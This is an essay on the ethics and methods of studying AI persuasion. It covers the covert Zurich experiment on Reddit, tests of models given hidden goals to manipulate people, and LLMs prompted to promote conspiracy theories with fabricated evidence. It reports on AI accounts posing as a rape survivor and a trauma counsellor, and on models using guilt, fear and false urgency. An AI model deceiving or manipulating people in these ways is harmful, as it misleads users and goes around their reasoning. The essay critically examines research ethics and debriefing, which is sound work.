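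The accounts claimed to be people, often with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9 per cent contained a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a personal experience. The invented identities were therefore a regular part of the method. An LLM labelled the comments, and the two researchers found no systematic errors in the 100 cases they checked.

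The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful, which means someone approved the story of the rape survivor. They also falsely told the profiling model, in its instructions, that the users had given informed consent and that it therefore didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

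### Review, disclosure and backlash

An ethics committee at the university reviewed the project in 2024, and the researchers described this review as approval. The committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. Its advice was not legally binding. The researchers then broke the forum's rules against undisclosed AI comments, and later admitted this and apologised.

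The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university declined to block publication on the grounds that the study yielded important insights and its risks were minimal. On 26 April, the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment and listed the accounts it had used.

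Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about the profiling of users, though she had not opened a formal investigation at that point. The university promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before experimenting on them. The researchers then decided not to publish.

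In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described the conditions she would have checked. A study without consent should carry only everyday risks, answer a question that no other method can, and promise knowledge valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Participants should learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. She also thinks researchers need permission from whoever is responsible for a community, as they would from a school's administration before experimenting on its pupils.

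The Zurich experiment does badly on this list. Hurst thinks that pretending to be a trauma therapist probably made it more than low-risk, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. The moderators hadn't given permission. The forum notice also came almost six weeks after they heard of the experiment, so it would miss anyone who had stopped reading the forum by then. But Hurst admits that as a committee member she might not have foreseen the invented identities.

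### How often the AI changed someone's mind

Reports of the results seem to contradict each other. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 per cent. The extended abstract gives rates of 16.8 per cent for the generic condition, 18.0 for the personalised one and 9.0 for the one trained on the community's style, compared with 2.7 for human replies.

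The denominators differ because the accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. The abstract doesn't give the number of posts in each condition. If the three conditions were equally large, their average rate was 14.6 per cent, or about 70 deltas. Even if all 478 posts had been in the most successful condition, there would have been only 86 deltas. At least 51 of the 137 deltas must therefore have come from comments outside the main analysis.

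| What is counted | Deltas | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comment | 137 | 1,783 comments | 7.7% |
| Posts in the analysis | About 70 | 478 posts | 14.6% |
| The same deltas, with deleted posts counted as failures | About 70 | 1,061 posts | 6.6% |

Follow-up comments in the same discussion could explain part of the gap between 1,061 posts and 1,783 comments. Other comments may have been hidden from users. The researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit's systems hid the comments of 21 of them within two weeks, and hidden comments can't earn deltas. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed covers 1,515 threads, also more than 1,061, so the published counts aren't fully consistent.

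Excluding deleted posts could have inflated the success rate. More than half of the posts were deleted after the AI had replied and so were left out of the analysis. People who hadn't found a convincing reply may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would bias the result in the same way as participants leaving an experiment early. Counting every deleted post as a failure gives a success rate of 6.6 per cent, still more than twice the human rate. But the abstract doesn't state whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts, so the claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive is less certain than it seems.

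The researchers also did not randomly assign posts to an AI or a human. The AI replied early and posted the draft it judged best out of 16, while the human rate includes every reply, even hurried ones from casual commenters. The researchers report that the AI's advantage held when they controlled for timing.

The researchers did randomly assign whether replies used personal data. Personalised replies succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones, but with about 159 posts in each condition, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. The part of the experiment that intruded most on people's privacy therefore had no detectable benefit, though the comparison was too small to detect the modest effect that larger studies of personalisation suggest.

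### Whether consenting participants would have been enough

The researchers defended the deception by arguing that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. In a statement quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they wrote that consent-based experiments cannot simulate how users would behave "in the presence of bad actors". Most earlier experiments had also paid their participants. The researchers added that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that the knowledge gained could help platforms defend themselves.

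Later evidence supports the first part of this. Revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. The setting matters too. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 participants, some of whom used a chatbot built for the study that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved attitudes by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

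Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. The two conditions differed in more than whether the intent was hidden, since the covert chatbot also had to wait for its subject to come up. But the result still shows that a standard experiment can be a poor guide to ordinary use, as the Zurich researchers said. It also shows that researchers can study covert persuasion over weeks without posting as fake people in someone else's forum.

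The moderators said it is "not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects", in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac. They pointed to OpenAI, which had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. This is a weak substitute because, although researchers can ask other people to judge an AI's reply to an old post, they can't find out whether it would have changed the original poster's mind. Paid volunteers who have agreed to some concealment are a better alternative, though they may care less about the subject than someone who has chosen to post about it.

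Field experiments offer another way to test persuasion without people knowing they are being tested, which is what the Zurich researchers wanted. In the Miami canvassing study, voters agreed to answer what looked like an unrelated survey and did not know it had anything to do with the person at their door. The researchers hid the connection between the survey and the visit, but the canvassers were who they said they were, and a visit from a canvasser is an ordinary event.

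The need for unaware participants therefore doesn't justify everything the Zurich researchers did. It could justify hiding which comments came from an AI, but not a false account of a rape, because the person checking the comments could have rejected every invented biography and still posted the rest. Those comments might have been less persuasive, but the difference would have been worth knowing. The researchers could also have tested invented identities on consenting participants and debriefed them straight afterwards.

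It also doesn't justify bypassing the moderators. They say they would have refused, so asking would probably have ended the experiment on that forum, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. The researchers could have approached other forums or recruited individual users who agreed that a few of the replies they received over the next six months might be part of a study. Those users would probably have stopped looking out for such replies after a few weeks. The sample would have been smaller and less typical, but in the Belmont Report's terms that is closer to inconvenience than to invalid research.

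A stronger objection to requiring moderators' permission is that some moderators have something to hide. Those who run a propaganda forum, for example, would never agree to a study of it. The Change My View moderators have helped researchers who observe their forum, but objected this time because the researchers were "actively manipulating members". Requiring permission only for interventions would still let researchers observe a hostile forum, provided they followed privacy rules.

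The moderators also have a point that individual consent doesn't address, because an author who agreed to take part could not agree on behalf of the people who read the AI's comments or spent time answering them. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. This is a larger version of the economists' worry, since one team gets its data while the harm falls on everyone else who uses the forum.

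Nobody has measured how much trust the forum lost. Bots were already common online, so the researchers could argue that they only exposed trust that was already unsafe. They note in their abstract that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. But Reddit had hidden most of the accounts within two weeks, so its defences were better than this suggests. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports the researchers' claim that the benefits of their work "substantially outweigh its risks". They were poorly placed to judge this, because they benefited from the publication and other people bore the risks.

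### Whether withholding the results helps

The moderators asked the university to prevent the study's publication because they thought publishing it would encourage other researchers to run similar studies. The university replied that suppressing the study would be out of proportion to the value of its insights.

Withholding a paper can't undo what happened on the forum, including any confidences that posters shared with a fictional survivor. Publication could add to the wrong by using people's data again without their permission, but the researchers could deal with this by contacting each poster and removing the data of anyone who objected. That would be worth doing whether or not they published.

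The case for withholding therefore depends on deterrence. Researchers want to publish, so losing a publication is a penalty, and it may matter more than a formal warning to people whose names never became public. The deterrent is weaker if the main findings circulate anyway, as they did here. The extended abstract is still available, newspapers repeated its figures, and Jaidka and Ahmed have published an analysis of the comments.

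The claim that AI is up to six times as persuasive as people on a real forum is circulating without the records needed to check it. Journals and universities could punish the researchers in other ways, such as by barring them from new studies with human participants for some years, and still require them to hand over anonymised results for independent analysis. Analysts could then find out how many posts were in each condition and what happened on the 583 posts that the researchers left out.

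## How researchers test manipulation without doing lasting harm

A researcher testing whether a chatbot can talk people into a bad investment can't let them lose their savings, even if they consent. She can make the investment imaginary, limit any loss to pennies, or recruit people who have no firm view. She can also correct false beliefs afterwards, or study what the chatbot says instead of how people react. Each of these precautions protects participants but makes the results less informative about serious manipulation.

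### Invented products

Akbulut and colleagues combined several of these precautions in their tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries, the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either exchanging at least five messages with the model or turning over one-sided information cards. The model always had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier of two funds. For some participants, the researchers told it to pursue this goal with specific manipulative tactics. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

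The finance participants divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in their local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. The health participants chose between two supplements, one more effective but more likely to cause side effects. The funds and supplements didn't exist, so nobody could lose savings or take an unsuitable pill because of the model's advice. The policies were real, but the campaigning charities that people could donate to afterwards were invented.

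The drawback of an invented supplement is that nobody already has an opinion about it or a friend who has tried it. Participants are therefore probably easier to persuade than a parent who has worried about the HPV vaccine for months. The researchers also stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look up the charities, which a suspicious person at home could have done in seconds. On the other hand, people may pay less attention to a product they will never use, which could make the effect smaller. An experiment on an invented product could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of the same conversation about a real one.

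Invented evidence can also leave people with false beliefs about real things. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes an experiment in which participants read about a made-up study suggesting that firefighters who like taking risks are better at their job, and were then told it was invented. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people kept the opinion after this kind of retraction. Something similar could happen with the supplements. One was a plant-based remedy that people had supposedly used for thousands of years without harm, and a participant might later remember this as a fact about plant remedies in general.

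### Small stakes

After the second rating, participants could act on their views. Those in the finance experiments could keep an extra bonus of £1 (or $1, or 60 rupees) or invest it, believing it could double, halve or stay the same. In the other experiments, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement or a donation to a charity. The researchers told them afterwards that the offers weren't real.

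In finance, 62 per cent of people invested the bonus after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 60 per cent after talking to the other version and 52 per cent after reading the cards. In policy, 15 per cent donated after talking to either version and 12 per cent after reading the cards. In health, 10 to 11 per cent of each group paid for the trial. The differences between the model and the cards were statistically significant only in finance.

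The money makes these results more convincing than ratings alone, but the finance result doesn't show that anyone acted against their own interests. A participant who invested could gain £1 but lose only 50 pence, so investing was a good bet unless she thought a loss was more than twice as likely as a gain. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, a change in behaviour is a harmful outcome only if it is bad for the person. Small stakes let researchers measure whether people act on what a chatbot tells them, but not whether they would still do so if it could ruin them.

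### How strong cards changed the health result

Akbulut and colleagues concluded that the model was least effective in health. The table shows why this conclusion is hard to interpret. Among people whose first rating was on the opposite side from the cards or the model, it gives the percentage whose second rating had crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Topic | Cards | Model with only a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
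|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers compared the groups using odds ratios. In policy, the odds of crossing were 0.96 after talking to the model told to manipulate (263 people crossed and about 273 didn't) and 0.46 after the cards, so the odds ratio was 2.10. The odds ratio in health was lower, at 1.42, because the health cards were more persuasive than the policy cards. A larger share of people crossed after talking to the model told to manipulate in health than in policy.

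Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be because they presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views in finance or the search results in policy. Alternatively, people's first preferences between two unfamiliar supplements may have been close to 50, so that a small change was enough to move them past it. A group that saw nothing between the two ratings would have shown how many people crossed 50 without any persuasion.

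The cards are only part of the explanation. The model with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, and participants rated both versions of the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other topics. The researchers think the model's safety training may have made it stick closely to the information it was given. But a company that looked only at the odds ratios might decide that the model was safe for health advice, even though more than half of the people who disagreed with it switched sides when it was told to manipulate them.

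### Participants who are still undecided

Researchers can also use a real topic instead of an invented one and recruit people who haven't made up their minds about it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,996 Americans. Its consent form warned that some information might not be accurate. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against the theory. They allowed the models to make up evidence in all but one of the paper's studies.

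| Model | Change in belief after arguments for the theory (points) | Change after arguments against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

A seventh model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince.

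None of the four studies had a control group that talked about something else. The gap of 25.7 points between the two directions in the first study is still reliable, but dividing it into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable because belief hardly changed in the control groups of the 2024 experiments that reduced conspiracy beliefs.

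Costello and colleagues chose undecided people mainly for a statistical reason, because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The choice also avoids hardening a believer's views or converting someone who had firmly rejected the theory. But it gives limited protection, because undecided people can move a long way. One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99 per cent confident after talking to GPT-4o. Because the experiment left out sceptics, it also cannot show whether an AI could convert one, which someone spreading a conspiracy theory would often need to do.

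To keep participants from spreading the theories, the researchers also asked them in the last study to write mock social media posts and say how likely they would be to share them. After Claude and Grok argued for a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by about 9 percentage points, which was not quite distinguishable from zero. When models argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 points. People may be more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim than about believing it. But a mock post has no audience, so the experiment measured what people expected to do, not what they would have done among friends who already believed the theory.

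### Correcting the belief in the same session

After an LLM had tried to convince them, participants read that the AI might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief fell 19.2 points after this correction, ending 5.8 points lower than before the persuasion. In the second, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points lower than before the persuasion. The participant whose belief had reached 99 per cent ended at 10 per cent.

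On average, these people left with more accurate beliefs than they arrived with, since an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. Comparing their beliefs before and after is the relevant way to judge whether taking part harmed them, but it doesn't rule out some remaining effect of the false arguments. In the first study, people who were misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below their starting belief, while people who heard only arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below, a difference of about 6 points. In the second study, the difference was almost 10 points.

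Some of this difference may be because the correction dealt with particular false claims, while the other conversation attacked the whole theory. The researchers could check this by giving another group a neutral chat followed by the arguments against the theory. If that group ended up believing the theory much less than the people who had been misled first, the false arguments would have had a lasting effect despite the correction.

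Some people's belief may also have stayed higher than before, which the averages wouldn't show. The arguments for one theory slightly raised belief in others that the conversation hadn't covered, but after the correction the researchers remeasured belief only in the original theory. Manipulation that uses true statements is harder to correct. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when instructed to use only accurate claims, partly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The correction would have to explain what the model had left out, since a list of false claims wouldn't help much.

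### Whether the correction lasts

Researchers rarely check whether their debriefings work. *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 346 papers from 2016 to 2021 that showed people misinformation with possible consequences outside the study. Only 27 per cent mentioned a debriefing, and one reported testing its effect. Some researchers had debriefed participants without reporting it. Among 97 papers whose authors answered a survey, 38 per cent mentioned a debriefing, but the authors reported one for 73 per cent. They had measured its effect in only 4 per cent of cases, and researchers who answer a survey about ethics may be more careful than those who don't.

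How well a debriefing corrects false beliefs depends on what it says. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a video of a theft and then asked questions containing false details, such as describing a woman's grey jacket as red. A week later, some participants given a typical debriefing still reported the false details. In a second experiment with 439 people, a debriefing that named and described the false details removed the effect.

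Few people care about the colour of a stranger's jacket, so they have little reason to resist a correction about it. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested debriefings on politically charged claims. False information about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Among people who received a standard debriefing before they answered, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in the control group. The 5.9-point reduction was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval about −1 to +13), so the debriefing could have done nothing or removed most of the effect. Standard debriefings worked more consistently on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

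Clayton and colleagues then tested a stronger debriefing. Right after answering the main questions, participants read a detailed fact-check and had to tick a box confirming that the study had shown them false information. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no detectable effect. That is a very large improvement, but the sentence people had to confirm also stated the correct answer, so they could have repeated it a minute later without believing it. Clayton and colleagues call for follow-up studies to test whether the change is sincere and lasting.

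Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, questioned people again one week after a detailed debriefing. The 1,547 participants, recruited through an Irish news site in 2020, had each read two of four invented stories about COVID-19. The follow-up included all four. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average truthfulness rating for invented stories fell from 28.9 to 20.6. The stories already corrected in the debriefing averaged 18.9 and the new ones 22.1, which suggests that the correction lasted at least a week.

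The debriefing did not convince everyone. Although it covered all four stories, 22 per cent of participants still said at the end of the follow-up that they believed the one claiming that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy known for misusing Facebook data. Only some of the 4,228 people who completed the original study returned for the follow-up, and those who did may have been unusually willing to listen to the researchers.

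Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant because they didn't want anyone to leave a study uncorrected during a pandemic, so they can't tell how much of the fall in belief would have happened without a debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus could leave some participants without a debriefing for a week because a false memory of a jacket does no damage. The best comparisons therefore come from studies of trivial falsehoods, on which debriefing is also likely to work best.

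Longer follow-ups have the same weakness. In *Fool me twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) contacted 630 people six months after they took part in a study of fabricated political news. According to Greene and Murphy's summary, these people were less likely than new participants to report false memories, both of the stories they had seen before and of new ones. That is encouraging, but they may simply have become suspicious of anything these researchers showed them.

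Implanted memories of personal experiences may be harder to correct. Greenspan and Loftus cite an experiment in which, after a debriefing, nearly 40 per cent of children still firmly believed invented memories of choking on a sweet or being abducted by a UFO. However, *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes debriefing as successful after another study that implanted detailed false memories.

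Overall, the evidence favours debriefings that name each falsehood and explain why it is wrong. Greene and colleagues also recommend checking that participants have understood, and giving people who leave early a button that takes them straight to the correction. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The quiz makes the debriefing harder to skip, but a participant can correctly answer that a supplement was invented and still be more willing to buy one like it. Researchers can detect this only by asking about the belief again, preferably some weeks later.

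### Scoring what the persuader says

Researchers can also protect people by checking whether a chatbot uses manipulative tactics, regardless of their effect. This doesn't require changing anyone's mind, and the participants can even be simulated. Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the chatbot had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal.

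None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions, which suggests that these tactics did not account for most of the persuasion. Among people who started on the other side, 49 per cent crossed the midpoint with one version and 46 per cent with the other. The true difference could be anywhere from about −3 to +10 percentage points, so the tactics may have had a modest effect that the experiment missed. A regulator who compared the versions by their conduct would rate the first as more than three times as manipulative, although the two were about equally persuasive.

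The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference on three of the twelve outcomes across all three topics, one in finance and two in health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the health conversations with more tactics were more persuasive.

People changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that guilt backfires. But because they differ in direction, it is hard to justify adding the tactics into one score.

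The count is uncertain. The model that searched for tactics agreed with expert labels on 95 per cent of clear examples, but it agreed with two human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen for its difficult cases. People also disagree about these cases. When experts labelled a small sample, their agreement with the other human raters was no better than chance.

Lying is easier to define than guilt-tripping, but it doesn't predict persuasion well either. When Costello and colleagues had models argue for conspiracy theories, 41 per cent of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 82 per cent of Grok's and 89 per cent of Gemini's. Yet Claude raised belief the most on average. The three models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so their order may be due to chance, but the results don't show that models were more persuasive when they made more false claims.

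Testing a model's conduct before a company releases it is still useful, because it can show whether the model will attempt manipulation at all. GPT-5.2, for example, rarely tried to promote the theories, and it didn't increase belief in them. Akbulut and colleagues add that manipulation wrongs people even if it fails, because it is an attempt to get around their reasoning. But if a model does attempt manipulation, researchers also need to measure the effect.

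Using simulated participants is the safest version of the test, but it gave rates more than twice as high as those that real participants encountered. The rates were 64.5 per cent with instructions to manipulate and 22.3 per cent without. The researchers could prompt the model more aggressively than they would have with people, and the simulated participants may also have provoked different replies.

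### From small effects to significant harm

The hidden goals in these experiments were deliberately mild, whereas the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies only when significant harm has occurred or is likely. Regulators can therefore act before harm occurs, but an ethical experiment can provide only part of the evidence that it is likely.

Researchers can measure effects at small stakes and extrapolate to larger ones. In the finance experiments, the model instructed to manipulate raised the share of people who risked £1 by 10 percentage points compared with the cards. Suppose researchers repeated the experiment with larger sums of their own money and found a rise of 8 points for £10 and 6 points for £100. If the effect kept falling by 2 points for each tenfold increase in the sum, it would be 2 points for £10,000.

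An effect measured with small stakes may not hold at larger ones. People might ask a relative before risking £1,000, and the effect could disappear. A chatbot that someone has trusted for months might have a much larger effect than one they started using ten minutes ago. People may also take risks with a researcher's money that they wouldn't take with their own. Testing several small stakes is better than testing one because it shows whether the effect shrinks as the stakes rise, but the estimate becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the largest sum tested.

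Even a large study can miss rare harm. In the Google DeepMind study, 6,812 people talked to the model. If the researchers had followed all of them for a year and found no serious harm, a standard rule would put the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval at 3 divided by the number of people, or about 1 in 2,300. Among 100 million users, there could still be up to around 44,000 cases. The average effect would not reveal these cases if the harm fell mainly on a few people who are ill, isolated or in debt.

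Researchers have the most reason to exclude vulnerable people, who are also the users the law is most concerned with. Akbulut and colleagues did not target them and leave this to future research. Their results from ordinary survey panel members may therefore be a poor guide to how manipulation affects vulnerable users. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States on 22 of 24 comparisons.

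Researchers can instead study people who have already been harmed. They might interview 200 victims of investment fraud and 200 similar people who were not defrauded, and find that 80 of the victims had taken financial advice from a chatbot, compared with 40 of the others. The odds of having taken such advice would then be 2.7 times as high among the victims. This evidence concerns losses large enough to matter, and collecting it exposes nobody to further manipulation.

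This evidence doesn't show that the chatbots caused the losses. People looking for quick profits may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to fall for a fraud. Victims also have more reason to search their memories for someone or something to blame. Chat records, shared with the users' permission, would show what the chatbot said and whether it said it before the person decided to invest, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Such cases are probably most useful for identifying tactics that researchers can test with small stakes.

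A third possibility is to randomise protection instead of manipulation. A company could give half of its users an extra safeguard, such as a warning when a conversation turns to moving large sums of money, and compare how many people in each half report serious losses. Nobody would face more risk than before. If 1 user in 1,000 suffered such a loss and the safeguard halved that number, the company would need about 47,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for a large company. The result would show how much harm the safeguard prevents, but not how much the chatbot causes in total. Researchers could justify such a trial only while they were unsure whether the safeguard worked, because once they knew it did, they would be withholding a known protection from half of the users.
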